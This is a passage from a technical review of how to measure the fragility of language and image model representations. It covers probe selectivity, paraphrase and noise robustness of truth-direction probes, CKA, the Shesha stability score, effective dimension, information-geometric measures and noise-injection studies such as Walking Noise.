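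Selectivity can also change during training in ways that accuracy does not. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, followed OLMo-2 7B and Pythia 6.9B through pre-training. For grammatical endings such as tense and plural, accuracy was high from the earliest checkpoint and barely improved, while selectivity rose quickly over the first few checkpoints, then levelled off. For a word's dictionary form, accuracy tended to fall during training as selectivity slowly rose. Part of that fall may have occurred because individual words became harder for probes to memorise, so accuracy alone could overstate how much information the model lost.

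### A test nobody has run

No published study appears to have compared critical noise with these other measures on the same activations. Raju's work on geometric stability comes closest in design. For 170 vision models and six image datasets, Raju trained probes on random halves of each representation's coordinates and measured how much the probes' accuracy varied. Raju tested whether geometric stability predicts this variation, using LogME, a score of how well a representation suits a task, as the main control. A similar design would suit critical noise, because it requires the new measure to predict something that simpler measures don't.

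Such a test could start from the LoRA experiment, with at least ten fine-tuned copies per text and the templated non-moral text added. At every layer, the experimenter would rescale the activations to unit RMS and record accuracy, average margin, loss at a fixed weight length, selectivity, codelength and exact critical noise. The experimenter would then change the models in a way not used to define any of these measures, such as fine-tuning them further on unrelated text or storing their weights in 4 bits, and record how much the accuracy of the existing probes drops. Critical noise would be worth adding if, among layers with equal clean accuracy, it predicted these drops better than the other measures combined.

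It probably wouldn't at a threshold of 0.6, but a threshold of 0.9 has a better chance because it depends more on the smallest margins.

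## Representations under changes to the input

In ordinary use, most perturbations are changes to the input text. When a user makes a typo, rephrases a question or switches language, the activations at every layer change. A representation of a property is fragile to such a change if the meaning of the text stays the same but an observer can no longer read the property from the activations. To measure this, an experimenter trains a probe on one phrasing, rewrites the test sentences without changing their meaning, and records how much worse the probe separates the classes and how far the activations moved.

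### How rewording differs from noise

If $h(x)$ is the activation for the original sentence and $h(x')$ the activation for the reworded one, the displacement is $\delta = h(x') - h(x)$. For a linear probe with weights $w$ and a sentence with label $y = \pm 1$, the margin changes from $m$ to

$$m' = m + y\,\frac{w \cdot \delta}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

The probe fails if the displacement towards its boundary is larger than $m$. The same formula holds for noise, but noise is independent of the sentence, so it moves an activation towards the boundary as often as away from it. Unlike noise, a rewording always gives an activation that the network itself produces. It can also move the activations of a whole class of sentences in the same direction, and much of that movement can lie along $w$ if the probe relies on the words that changed.

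Noise lowers a good probe's accuracy towards 50%, whereas a change of wording can lower it towards zero. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) cites an example from Marks and Tegmark's work on truth directions, which are directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones. A probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another was right on only 7% of "smaller than" statements in a 13-billion-parameter model, and on 55% in a 70-billion-parameter one. Swapping "larger" for "smaller" is not a paraphrase, because it reverses the statement's truth. But the smaller model's probe had presumably learned whether the first number was the larger one, so changing one word made it wrong almost every time.

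As with other disturbances, a probe trained on the original text may fail on the altered text even though a newly trained one could still detect the property. Many of these studies report AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is chance). AUC doesn't depend on where the decision boundary lies. If translation into French shifted every activation by the same vector, AUC would stay the same even if every sentence landed on one side of the old boundary and accuracy fell to 50%.

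### Word swaps and syntax

*Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska, 2022) tests the language models BERT and RoBERTa alongside GloVe and Word2Vec, which give each word the same vector in every context. The paper calls a representation syntactically robust if small changes to the activations lead to only a small loss on every probing task. The four tasks are to reconstruct a sentence's syntax tree, tag parts of speech, find the root of the tree and estimate its depth.

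One method of altering sentences replaced words with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and kept the version that changed an automatic parse of the sentence least. The other used words predicted by GPT-2, which suit the context but may alter the syntax. The results approximate a worst case because they come from whichever of several altered versions of each sentence lowered the probe's performance most.

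The distance a representation moved was a poor guide to how much accuracy it lost at finding the root. Replacing up to two words with synonyms lowered this accuracy by 44 to 61 percentage points, depending on the representation, although the average cosine similarity between the original and altered representations was still between 0.90 and 0.98. GPT-2's replacements moved BERT's last layer about 60% further than the synonyms did, but lowered accuracy by 55 points instead of 50.

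The results are weaker evidence about the representations than the title suggests. Some of the most disruptive "synonyms" broke the sentence, as when "Environment Canada" became "surround Canada". The probes were also large, with around 10 million parameters, and may have overfitted to the words in their training sentences. Root accuracy fell by 44 points even with GloVe, where replacing two words leaves the vectors for all the other words unchanged, which suggests overfitting. Much of the brittleness may therefore come from the probes.

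### Do truth directions survive?

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) avoided this ambiguity by training and testing each probe on the altered text. The study used ten models from four families and four datasets of true and false statements. The alterations were typos, stray punctuation, the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negation, and translation into French and Spanish. The study measured how unfamiliar each altered dataset was by its perplexity, which is high when the model assigns the text low probability.

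On simple factual statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96, but their AUC fell as perplexity rose. Asking the model directly whether a statement was true gave a steeper decline (slope −0.64) than the linear probe (−0.43). Larger models were not generally more robust. The non-linear probe's AUC fell fastest on the 70-billion-parameter Llama (−1.53) and slowest on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma (−0.07). Translation lowered AUC markedly even though it barely changed perplexity.

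Negation had almost no effect on the non-linear probe. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that existing probes of this type failed on negated statements. Haller and colleagues conclude that those trained probes were at fault, since a new probe could still separate true from false.

The data don't fully support their broader conclusion that models hold shallow knowledge. A typo in a city's name can remove the information needed to identify the city, so a model may know the fact but fail to recognise the question. They also left out free paraphrases, because these are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

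*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested a mild form of rewording. It trained a probe to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, then tested it on unseen questions whose answers used templates such as "Simply put, [answer]". The probe reached an AUC of 0.926, which rules out dependence on the exact opening words, but the answers themselves were not reworded.

More varied training text can also make a probe less brittle. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that when Marks and Tegmark trained probes on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, the probes reached 97% on statements about Spanish-English translation at both model sizes. A classifier given only the wording scored 49%.

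Other studies disagree about how well truth directions generalise. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that they generalise well across logical transformations and question answering. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions depend strongly on the layer and the type of task, and that instructing the model to judge correctness changes how well probes generalise. A study of one layer with one prompt could therefore find either good or poor generalisation.

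Results across languages are mixed too. *CrossHallu* (2026) found that probes for hallucinations, or false statements by a model, generally transfer better between subject areas than between English and Arabic. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) tested a more complex detector on English data translated into French, Bangla and Amharic. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) describes that detector's transfer as strong, but the *MultiHaluDet* test used only 100 items per language from each dataset.

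### Why some movements change the answer

A probe can fail while the model still answers correctly. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, studied errors in the model's answers. They use "semantic fragility" to mean that a correct answer becomes wrong after a rewrite that leaves the task unchanged. They applied six kinds of rewrite to 500 multiple-choice questions. When the model had answered the original question correctly, 8.1% of rewrites caused an error in Qwen3-32B and 7.2% in Gemma 4 31B.

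They first tried an approximation much like the margin formula above. At a middle layer of Qwen, they used the displacement to estimate how far the correct answer's lead over its rivals would shrink, and predicted an error if the lead would vanish. This method almost never predicted an error. When used to rank rewrites by how likely they were to fail, the estimate had an AUC of 0.683, compared with 0.869 for the original lead alone. The margin formula is exact for a linear probe, but the layers between a mid-network activation and the answer are not linear.

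A better predictor combined the original lead with two measurements from a window of late layers: the distance between the original and the rewrite at the start of the window, and how much that distance grew inside it. The AUC rose to 0.953 for Qwen and 0.910 for Gemma, on questions and kinds of rewrite not used in the fitting. However, Hu and colleagues chose the windows using the same benchmark. On a second benchmark, where Qwen made only 15 errors, the lead alone did better than the combination (0.956 against 0.926).

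Even the combined predictor omits direction. The displacement leaving the window can be written as

$$\delta_{\text{out}} = (1+q)\,\delta_{\text{in}} + r, \qquad r \perp \delta_{\text{in}},$$

where $q$ is the change along the incoming displacement and $r$ is the part at right angles to it. The growth in distance depends on $q$ and the length of $r$, but not on where $r$ points. To test whether that matters, Hu and colleagues took a failed and a successful rewrite of the same question and gave one the other's direction of $r$, keeping $q$ and all the lengths fixed. This corrected 33 of 44 failures (75%), compared with about 39% for random directions matched for the size of the change. The reverse swap broke 34% of correct answers, against about 1% for random directions.

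Another experiment moved the activations of 72 failed rewrites halfway back towards those of the originals. This corrected 51% of the failures, while random steps of the same length corrected 3%. A small movement can therefore affect the answer more than a large one in a harmless direction.

The harmful direction depends on context. When Hu and colleagues rearranged the answer options on the second benchmark, 28 of the 32 rewrites that failed in at least one of the four orders failed in only one, and none failed in all four. Their corrections also require the activations for the original question, which wouldn't be available when a model is in use.

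Some rewrites may also have changed the task. In an AI-assisted check of 600 rewrites, three of the six kinds failed a conservative test of equivalence. The predictor's AUC was still 0.953 on the rewrites that passed, although these included only 19 errors.

### Responses that disappear

*DECAF* (You, 2026) uses "fragility" for almost the opposite outcome. The method takes two inputs that differ in one factor, such as the floor colour in an image, and gradually reveals both from the same blank starting point. At each stage $t$ it records the difference $r(t)$ between the model's scores for the two inputs. The difference for the complete inputs is $d$, and the experimenter chooses a threshold $\epsilon$ below which $d$ counts as negligible.

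- If $|d| \ge \epsilon$, any response with the same sign as $d$ is evidence, and any response with the opposite sign is contradiction.
- If $|d| < \epsilon$, the whole response $|r(t)|$ is fragility.

The three parts, averaged over stages and pairs, add up to the total size of the response. If changing the floor colour shifts a score by 0.3 when the images are half revealed but not at all at the end, the 0.3 counts as fragility.

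You's paper checks these labels against behaviour measured separately. Across 135 classifiers trained on a table of forest data, among pairs with a negligible final difference, fragility had a rank correlation of 0.974 with how often the factor changed predictions in another context, compared with 0.588 for the total response. Fragility also depends heavily on how the inputs are revealed. In an audit of image classifiers, changing only the reveal path raised fragility more than fourfold but hardly affected evidence. The paper acknowledges that the measure can't distinguish real uncertainty from the effect of showing a model unnatural, half-revealed inputs. The method uses only model outputs, and the experiments cover images and tables, not language models.

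A rewrite that makes a correct answer wrong normally produces a large final difference, so You's method would classify the response as evidence or contradiction rather than fragility.

| Work | Term | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson | Fragile | A probe's accuracy falls below 60% under little noise |
| La Malfa and colleagues | Fragile, brittle | A probe does much worse after a few words change |
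| Haller and colleagues | Brittle | New probes separate true from false less well as text becomes less familiar |
| Hu and colleagues | Semantic fragility | A rewrite of the same task turns a correct answer wrong |
| You | Fragility | The output responds to a factor on partial inputs, but negligibly on complete ones |

### Robust to noise, fragile to a paraphrase

Suppose a layer resembles those of OLMo-2 1B after RMS normalization, with activations that have a norm of about 45, a margin of 3.5 for every test sentence, and a critical noise of about 14. Suppose also that the probe relies mainly on loaded words such as "betrayed".

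| Disturbance to "She betrayed the woman" | Length | Movement towards the boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 1 | 45 | About 1, in either direction | Right 99.98% of the time |
| "Yesterday she betrayed the woman" | 9 | 0.9 | Right |
| "She told the woman's secret to her enemies" | 4.5 | 4.05 | Wrong |

The last sentence moves the activation by only a tenth of its length, but 90% of that movement is along the probe's direction, which is an extreme case. If the cosine between the movement and the probe's direction were 0.4, a paraphrase would need to move the activation by 8.75, or about a fifth of its length, to reach the boundary.

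*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) seems to provide a real example. Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, then trained probes to tell the copies' activations apart. In late layers, the probes' AUC stayed at 0.98 or higher under noise with $\sigma = 2$. On paraphrased questions, it was between 0.52 and 0.59.

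Both parts of the comparison are uncertain. The noise affected only the "dishonest" copy's activations, and when Zolfaghari added noise to both copies, AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.86. The original computing environment was lost, so the paraphrase test used copies whose fine-tuning settings may have differed from those in the main experiment. Such a difference could explain the odd result that the probes transferred well to entirely new exam questions, with an AUC of 0.91 or higher, but failed on rewordings of familiar ones.

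The invented layer is enough to show why critical noise can't forecast robustness to paraphrase by itself. If paraphrases move a group of sentences towards the boundary by $b$ on average, with a normal spread of $s$, the probe's accuracy on that group is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-b}{s}\right).$$

With $m = 3.5$, $b = 4$ and $s = 0.5$, a layer's accuracy on paraphrases is 16%. In another layer with $m = 1$, $b = 0.2$ and $s = 0.4$, it is 98%, even though critical noise is only about 4. The first layer tolerates more noise but does far worse on paraphrases. Reblitz-Richardson recommends raw critical noise for questions about adversarial robustness and stability under fine-tuning, but for paraphrases, critical noise provides only $m$. It would rank layers correctly if paraphrases moved the activations in each layer by about the same amount along its probe's direction, which nobody has tested for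 the moral probes.

The word-only classifier succeeds on the betrayed/greeted pairs, which raises some concern that a probe could also do well there by relying on loaded words. The compositional probe transfers between constructions, which is more encouraging, but it is a different probe trained on different sentences. Measuring $b$ and $s$ directly would require carefully paraphrasing each of the 96 test sentences once and running the model one more time.

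## Stability of the whole geometry

A linear probe's accuracy and critical noise depend on only one direction in a layer. To tell whether the whole arrangement of activations is fragile, a researcher has to look at the distances among all the inputs. Raju's geometric stability is the most developed measure of this kind.

### Comparing two geometries

The distances between a layer's representations of $n$ inputs form an $n \times n$ table called a representational dissimilarity matrix. A researcher can compare two layers, or one layer before and after a perturbation, by correlating the entries of the two matrices.

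Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a common alternative that uses inner products instead of distances. Let $X$ hold the activations, with one row per input and each column's mean subtracted. The Gram matrix $K = XX^\top$ contains the inner product of every pair of inputs. For a second representation with Gram matrix $L$, linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two matrices:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

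Centered kernel alignment (CKA) equals 1 if the two geometries match up to rotation and overall size. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that CKA can also be interpreted in terms of probes. If one fits the best linear readout of each representation on many random tasks, with a fixed kind of penalty on the weights, CKA is the normalized average agreement between the two readouts.

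That average is dominated by a few directions, because each direction counts in proportion to the square of its variance. If a researcher deletes some principal directions, the CKA between the original layer and what is left is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}}.$$

In a layer with variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1, deleting the three small directions leaves CKA at 0.9998, even if the layer's only moral content was in one of them. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same problem in BERT. They deleted directions from its last layer, smallest first, and compared the change in CKA with the difference between two BERTs trained from different random seeds. The change exceeded that baseline only after they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen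 from 80% to 63%.

CKA can also drop sharply when a representation has barely changed. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a case in which moving a single input reduced the CKA of two identical representations almost to zero, although the classes stayed as separable as before. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports similar drops after disturbing 2% of the inputs. So if a researcher adds noise to a layer and reports only the CKA between its representations before and after, the result is little evidence that the layer is either fragile or robust.

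### Comparing a geometry with itself

Raju's measure, called Shesha, needs only one representation. For 480 sentences and a layer with 2,048 coordinates, it works as follows:

1. Split the coordinates at random into two halves of 1,024.
2. Within each half, compute the cosine distance $1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\lVert b\rVert}$ between every pair of sentences. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 2 for opposite ones.
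3. Rank the 114,960 distances in each half and correlate the two rankings (Spearman's correlation).
4. Repeat with 30 random splits and average.

A score near 1 means that both halves of the coordinates give the same pattern of distances, and a score near 0 means that the two patterns are unrelated. Because Shesha compares the halves with each other and not with the full layer, the score can be near 0 even when each half correlates strongly with the full pattern. For example, if each sentence's vector has the same length in both halves, the full cosine distance is the average of the two half distances. Two unrelated halves whose distances vary equally would each have a correlation of about 0.7 with the full pattern.

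The invented layers from the earlier critical noise example show what Shesha adds. The scores below follow from the definition, with faint random noise added to the previously empty coordinates.

| Layer | Raw σ* | Shesha |
|---|---|---|
| 16 coordinates at ±1 | 15.8 | 1 |
| One coordinate at ±4, 15 nearly empty | 15.8 | About 0 |
| 16 coordinates at ±8 | 126 | 1 |
| 16 coordinates at ±1, one unrelated at ±100 | 15.8 | About 0.45 |

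Unlike raw critical noise, Shesha separates the first two layers and ignores overall activation scale, but outliers can distort it. In the last layer, the large coordinate falls in only one half of each split and dominates the distances there. This lowers the score even though the other 16 coordinates are unchanged.

### A rotation can change the score

Shesha separates the first two layers because it depends on the coordinate axes. Suppose someone rotates a layer, replacing $X$ with $Y = XQ$ for an orthogonal matrix $Q$ (one with $QQ^\top = I$). The Gram matrix is unchanged:

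$$YY^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top.$$

All lengths, distances and angles between inputs are therefore unchanged too, and the CKA between $X$ and $Y$ is exactly 1. But the rotation can change the geometry computed from only half of the coordinates. Let $P$ be the diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates in that half and zeros elsewhere. The half's Gram matrix is $XPX^\top$ before the rotation and $XQPQ^\top X^\top$ after it. These generally differ because $QPQ^\top$ selects different directions from $P$.

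Raju uses an example small enough to check by hand to prove that the score itself can change. Four sentences combine two moral values with two topics (these labels are added here for illustration). Coordinates 1 and 3 each represent the moral value as ±2, and coordinates 2 and 4 each represent the topic as ±1. Of the three ways to split the four coordinates in half, two put one moral and one topic coordinate in each half, so the correlation between the halves is 1. The third puts both moral coordinates in one half and both topic coordinates in the other, which gives −1/2. The average over the three splits is 1/2.

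Rotating coordinates 1 and 3 within their plane can leave the moral value as ±0.4 in one and ±2.8 in the other. In each of the two mixed splits, one half then ranks distances mainly by topic and the other mainly by moral value, so the correlation between the halves falls from 1 to 1/2. The third split still gives −1/2, so Shesha is 1/6.

A larger demonstration has 200 inputs and 64 coordinates, with each coordinate a random mixture of the same five underlying variables plus a little noise. Shesha is 0.903. After a rotation that lines the axes up with the principal directions, Shesha falls to −0.008, while CKA is still 1.000. The rotation takes what was spread across all the coordinates and puts nearly all of it in a few, and each half of the coordinates gets a different few.

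### How stability and similarity move together or apart

Raju computed both measures for 2,463 configurations. Each configuration paired a representation with a change to it, such as deleting coordinates, adding noise or projecting it onto random directions. Raju calculated Shesha from the changed version alone and used CKA to compare that version with reference versions of the same data.

For 1,278 configurations with changes of these kinds, CKA and Shesha had a rank correlation of +0.75. For another 948, Raju kept only the leading principal directions and used them as the new axes, and the correlation was −0.47. As Raju kept more directions, CKA rose and Shesha fell. With 300 directions in language models, CKA was 0.993, but Shesha had dropped from 0.761 to −0.098.

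The negative correlation is less surprising than it looks because principal coordinates are uncorrelated by construction, which largely removes redundancy between the halves whatever the network has learned. The correlation confirms on real data that the choice of axes matters, but it isn't evidence that networks with well-preserved geometry tend to be unstable. The collection also provides little evidence about language models. Brain recordings, proteins and gene activity make up 2,015 of the configurations, while language accounts for 127, built from four small sentence encoders.

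A training experiment gives better evidence on whether measuring stability adds information beyond accuracy. Raju trained image classifiers with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they move slightly, and varied its strength. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, test accuracy stayed between 94.9% and 95.6%. Mean Shesha rose from 0.806 with ordinary training to 0.872, and it increased for all 15 random seeds. On the harder CIFAR-100, mean Shesha rose only from 0.805 to 0.822, again for every seed. These differences between similarly accurate networks are much better replicated than those in the critical noise comparison, which relied on single fine-tuned copies. The experiment doesn't show that the more stable networks were better in any other way.

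### Does instability matter for probes?

The results for DINOv2, a family of image models trained without labels, make it hard to treat low stability as a defect. Raju tested 170 vision models from 36 families, including DINOv2. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of flower photographs, DINOv2 ranked first or second for transfer, as estimated by LogME, and last or next to last for stability. It was in the bottom quarter for stability on five of the six datasets, but among the most stable on the sixth, which contained satellite images. Across the other 35 families, transfer and stability were only weakly related (+0.21, not significant).

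Low dimensionality does not explain low stability either. DINOv2 had the highest participation ratio of any family on CIFAR-10, about 99 against an average of 52. Across all models, participation ratio and stability were negatively correlated.

Raju tested probes on random halves of the coordinates, using 100 halves for each model and dataset, and found the following correlations between Shesha and the spread in probe accuracy. A negative correlation means that more stable models had more consistent probes.

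| Dataset | No control | Controlling for LogME | Controlling for mean probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.29 | −0.32 | −0.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.34 | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Textures | −0.41 | −0.37 | −0.53 |
| Satellite images | −0.69 | −0.45 | −0.57 |
| Pets | −0.12 | −0.35 | −0.14 |
| Flowers | +0.38 | +0.09 | −0.07 |

Without controls, the link is clear on four datasets, weak on pets and reversed on flowers. It holds on five datasets only after Raju controls for LogME. LogME is a more consistent predictor than Shesha (−0.51 to −0.94 after controlling for Shesha). The last column is the most direct test of whether stability adds to probing accuracy. Stability does add to it on four datasets, but the correlations for pets and flowers are not significant.

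This is real but limited support. Many of the 170 models are close relatives, so they provide less independent evidence than 170 unrelated models would. The outcome is also similar to the measure, since both depend on random halves of the same coordinates. The differences in probe accuracy between halves can also be tiny. On flowers, they are only 0.05 percentage points for DINOv2, which has the least stable geometry of all 36 families but the most consistent probes. A probe can distinguish the flowers using either half of DINOv2's coordinates, even though the two halves arrange them differently.

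Stability didn't predict robustness to corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, it was unrelated to how much transfer score models lost under blur, noise and similar changes. On CIFAR-10, more stable models tended to lose slightly more, but the relationship was weak.

### Are the axes arbitrary?

A network may have no use for the distinction that Shesha draws. As Harvey and colleagues point out, rotating the activations doesn't affect the accuracy of a linear decoder with an intercept and the usual penalty on squared weights. A following layer that starts by multiplying by a matrix $W$ can compensate just as easily, because

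$$(XQ)(Q^\top W) = XW.$$

Two networks could therefore give identical outputs for every input and support equally accurate probes, yet have Shesha scores of 0.9 and near zero. On this view, the score describes how the representation is expressed, not the information the network can extract from it.

Raju accepts that this is a concern and recommends Shesha for work in which the coordinates matter, such as pruning units or training probes on some of them. In neuroscience the coordinates are cells, so they are not arbitrary. *Geometric Phase Transition Enables Extreme Hippocampal Memory Capacity* (2026), for example, applies Shesha to populations of hippocampal neurons.

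There is also evidence that the axes of trained networks aren't random. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) gradually rotated the representations of image classifiers and found that the original axes of separately trained networks matched better than chance. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) repeated the test with language models. In nearly every comparison, the original axes matched better than randomly rotated ones but worse than the best possible alignment. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that individual units inside a model's feed-forward blocks form as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's.

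The feed-forward units are a favourable case for the reply, since each passes through its own nonlinear function and the next matrix can't simply undo a rotation made before that step. The layer outputs that Reblitz-Richardson probes have no such function applied to each coordinate, although normalization gains still act along the axes. The reply shows that the axes carry some reproducible structure, so a Shesha score isn't just an artefact of the chosen coordinates. It leaves open whether a network with a low score has trouble using its representation, and DINOv2 suggests that it doesn't.

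### Noise, effective dimension and accuracy

Measures that are unaffected by rotation avoid this objection. The simplest is the participation ratio, which Yadav (2026) calls effective dimension in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. Yadav added Gaussian noise to the layer just before the output in three image classifiers. As the noise grew, effective dimension rose and accuracy fell, and the two changes had a correlation of −0.94 over 21 measurements. Yadav concludes that noise damages the geometry and that this damage causes the loss of accuracy.

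The experiment fits a simpler explanation, in which noise drives both. Independent noise adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance in every direction. For a layer with $d$ coordinates, total variance $T$ and a clean effective dimension of $D_0$, the new value is

$$D(\sigma) = \frac{(T + d\sigma^2)^2}{T^2/D_0 + 2T\sigma^2 + d\sigma^4}.$$

This formula contains no accuracy, labels or classifier. For ResNet18, one of the three networks, $d = 512$ and $D_0 = 9.8$. The paper doesn't give $T$, but choosing $T = 32$ reproduces all the measurements to within about 6%:

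| Noise level σ | Effective dimension, measured | Effective dimension, from the formula | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.3 | 13.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | 26.6 | 25.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 | 55.9 | 53.3 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | 104.5 | 101.5 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 166.6 | 167.9 | −0.9 |
| 0.6 | 228.8 | 241.3 | −1.5 |

The rise in effective dimension is thus the expected result of adding noise to 512 numbers, and it needn't reduce accuracy. With ten classes, the final classifier depends on at most ten directions of the layer, so noise confined to the other 502 would raise effective dimension about as much without changing any answers.

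The pooled correlation also hides large differences between the networks. At the highest noise level, effective dimension rose by about 218 in the two ResNets, which lost only 1.5 and 1.7 points of accuracy. In DenseNet121, it rose by 666 and accuracy fell by 75.7 points, almost to chance. Per unit of increase in effective dimension, DenseNet121 lost about 16 times as much accuracy as ResNet18. Yadav attributes DenseNet121's larger loss to noise spreading through its many internal connections. But the noise entered after those connections, just before the final classifier, so the loss remains unexplained.

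Yadav's other results don't support a causal role for effective dimension either. Across 52 pretrained image classifiers, higher effective dimension in the last layer went with higher accuracy, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.75 on two datasets after controlling for model size. Across eight language encoders trained to classify sentiment, the relationship reversed (−0.90 with the same control). Yadav also lowered effective dimension in ResNet18 by discarding its smallest principal directions. Keeping 95% of the variance had almost no effect on accuracy, but keeping 80% lowered it by about three points. Accuracy can therefore drop whether effective dimension rises or falls. The drop seems to depend on whether the disturbance reaches the directions the classifier uses, which effective dimension doesn't measure.

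### A measure from information geometry

Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, tests a more elaborate measure against a plain one, which makes the result easier to judge. It summarizes a layer by its covariance matrix divided by its total variance. Call this matrix $\rho$. The Bures distance between two such matrices is

$$d_B(\rho,\rho') = \sqrt{2 - 2F}, \qquad F = \mathrm{Tr}\sqrt{\sqrt{\rho}\,\rho'\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

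If the two layers have the same principal directions, with variance shares $p_i$ and $q_i$, then $F$ is $\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$, which is 1 when the shares match. The sensitivity measure is called quantum Fisher information, although the network is not quantum. For a small change of size $\epsilon$ in one input factor, it is approximately $4d_B^2/\epsilon^2$, so it is large when a small change in the factor changes the covariance a lot.

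In the main test, each input had eight numbers, and the correct class depended only on the signs of the first two. Before training, these two accounted for 22% of the sensitivity of a small network's last hidden layer, close to the 25% expected if all eight counted equally. After training, they accounted for 93.1%. The baseline, which measures how far the activations move when an input factor changes, gave 84.1%. A method that also used the correct labels gave 99.7%. These are averages over ten random seeds, with confidence intervals narrow enough to make the geometric measure's nine-point advantage over the baseline credible. But the baseline also identifies the relevant factors, so most of the result can be obtained without the extra geometry.

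Unlike Shesha, the measure does not depend on the choice of axes. Krishnagopal applied the same rotation to the hidden layer at every checkpoint, and no statistic of the layer's path through training changed. For the same reason, the measure gives the same result whether a property is copied across 16 coordinates or held in one large coordinate.

Krishnagopal also added up the Bures distances between successive checkpoints and divided the total by the distance from the first checkpoint to the last. This ratio, called tortuosity, is 1 for a direct path and higher for a winding one. Across 120 runs, with task complexity held fixed, networks with more winding paths changed more during 30 further epochs of training (standardized coefficient 0.87) and after small random changes to their weights (0.51). The distance from the first checkpoint to the last did not predict either kind of change.

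The link with further training may simply arise because a representation that is still moving quickly near the end of training accumulates a longer path and will probably keep moving afterwards. Adding the distance covered in the last few epochs to the regression would test this. The link with random weight changes is harder to explain away, but the regression doesn't include accuracy or loss, so it is unclear whether tortuosity predicts anything that those measures would miss. The networks in this test had only 96 hidden units, and nobody has yet reported the same analysis for a language model.

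## How a model's output responds to disturbed activations

A change in a layer's geometry does not necessarily affect the model's output. An experimenter measures how fragile the output is by disturbing activations during a run and recording how the output changes, so the measurement is already causal.

Early studies damaged the network's weights. Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed over 70% of the connections in a top layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, and its performance fell by less than 30%. The same damage to the first convolutional layer reduced its performance almost to chance. Later researchers left the weights unchanged and added noise to the activations.

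### Noise and task accuracy

Analog chips could run neural networks on less energy than digital ones, but their arithmetic is imprecise. To find out which layers would suffer most, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, added Gaussian noise to one layer of a small image or speech classifier at a time. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the network's accuracy:

$$A(\sigma) = a_{\min} + \frac{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}{1+e^{(\sigma-\mu)/s}}$$

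Here $a_{\max}$ is the highest accuracy, $a_{\min}$ is normally chance, and $s$ sets how gradually accuracy falls. The robustness measure is $\mu$, the noise level at which accuracy is halfway between $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$. For a ten-class task with a maximum accuracy of 70% and chance at 10%, the halfway accuracy is 40%.

Like critical noise, the midpoint noise level is the amount of Gaussian noise that brings an accuracy down to a threshold. But here it is the network's own task accuracy, measured after the noise has passed through the rest of the network. The curve also gives a continuous value with an error estimate, which avoids the rounding and much of the censoring that distort critical noise.

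Another advantage of the halfway threshold is that it can keep a difference in accuracy from looking like a difference in fragility, so probe studies could also use it. In the invented layer from earlier, every sentence lies at distance 5 from the boundary and the probe gets 77% of them right. Its critical noise is 10.4, compared with 19.7 for a layer with the same distances and no mistakes. With a threshold halfway between clean accuracy and chance, both layers fail at a noise level of 7.4.

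Activation scale affects Walking Noise as much as it affects critical noise. When Borras and colleagues trained networks with noise, the networks became more robust largely by learning larger weights, which increased the activations relative to the noise. This happened mainly in networks with batch normalization, which rescales activations to a standard size between layers. When the researchers kept weights between −1 and 1, average weight sizes differed from those in unrestricted networks by a factor of 13 to 51, and robustness fell.

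The type of noise also matters, since a layer can withstand extreme noise of one kind and fail under a modest amount of another. When noise multiplied the activations instead of being added to them, some layers lost at most ten points of accuracy even at a standard deviation of $10^{10}$. These networks had learned to code information as zero or non-zero, and multiplying zero by anything leaves it at zero.

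Borras and colleagues also used the measure to decide how many times to run each layer. Averaging $N$ runs of a layer reduces its noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so they gave more runs to the layers with low midpoint noise levels. With the total number of runs fixed, accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 68% to 87% in one network. The gains on small photographs were only 2 to 5 points. These results are modest evidence that the measure is useful, and critical noise still lacks evidence of this kind.

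### Noise that drowns out the input

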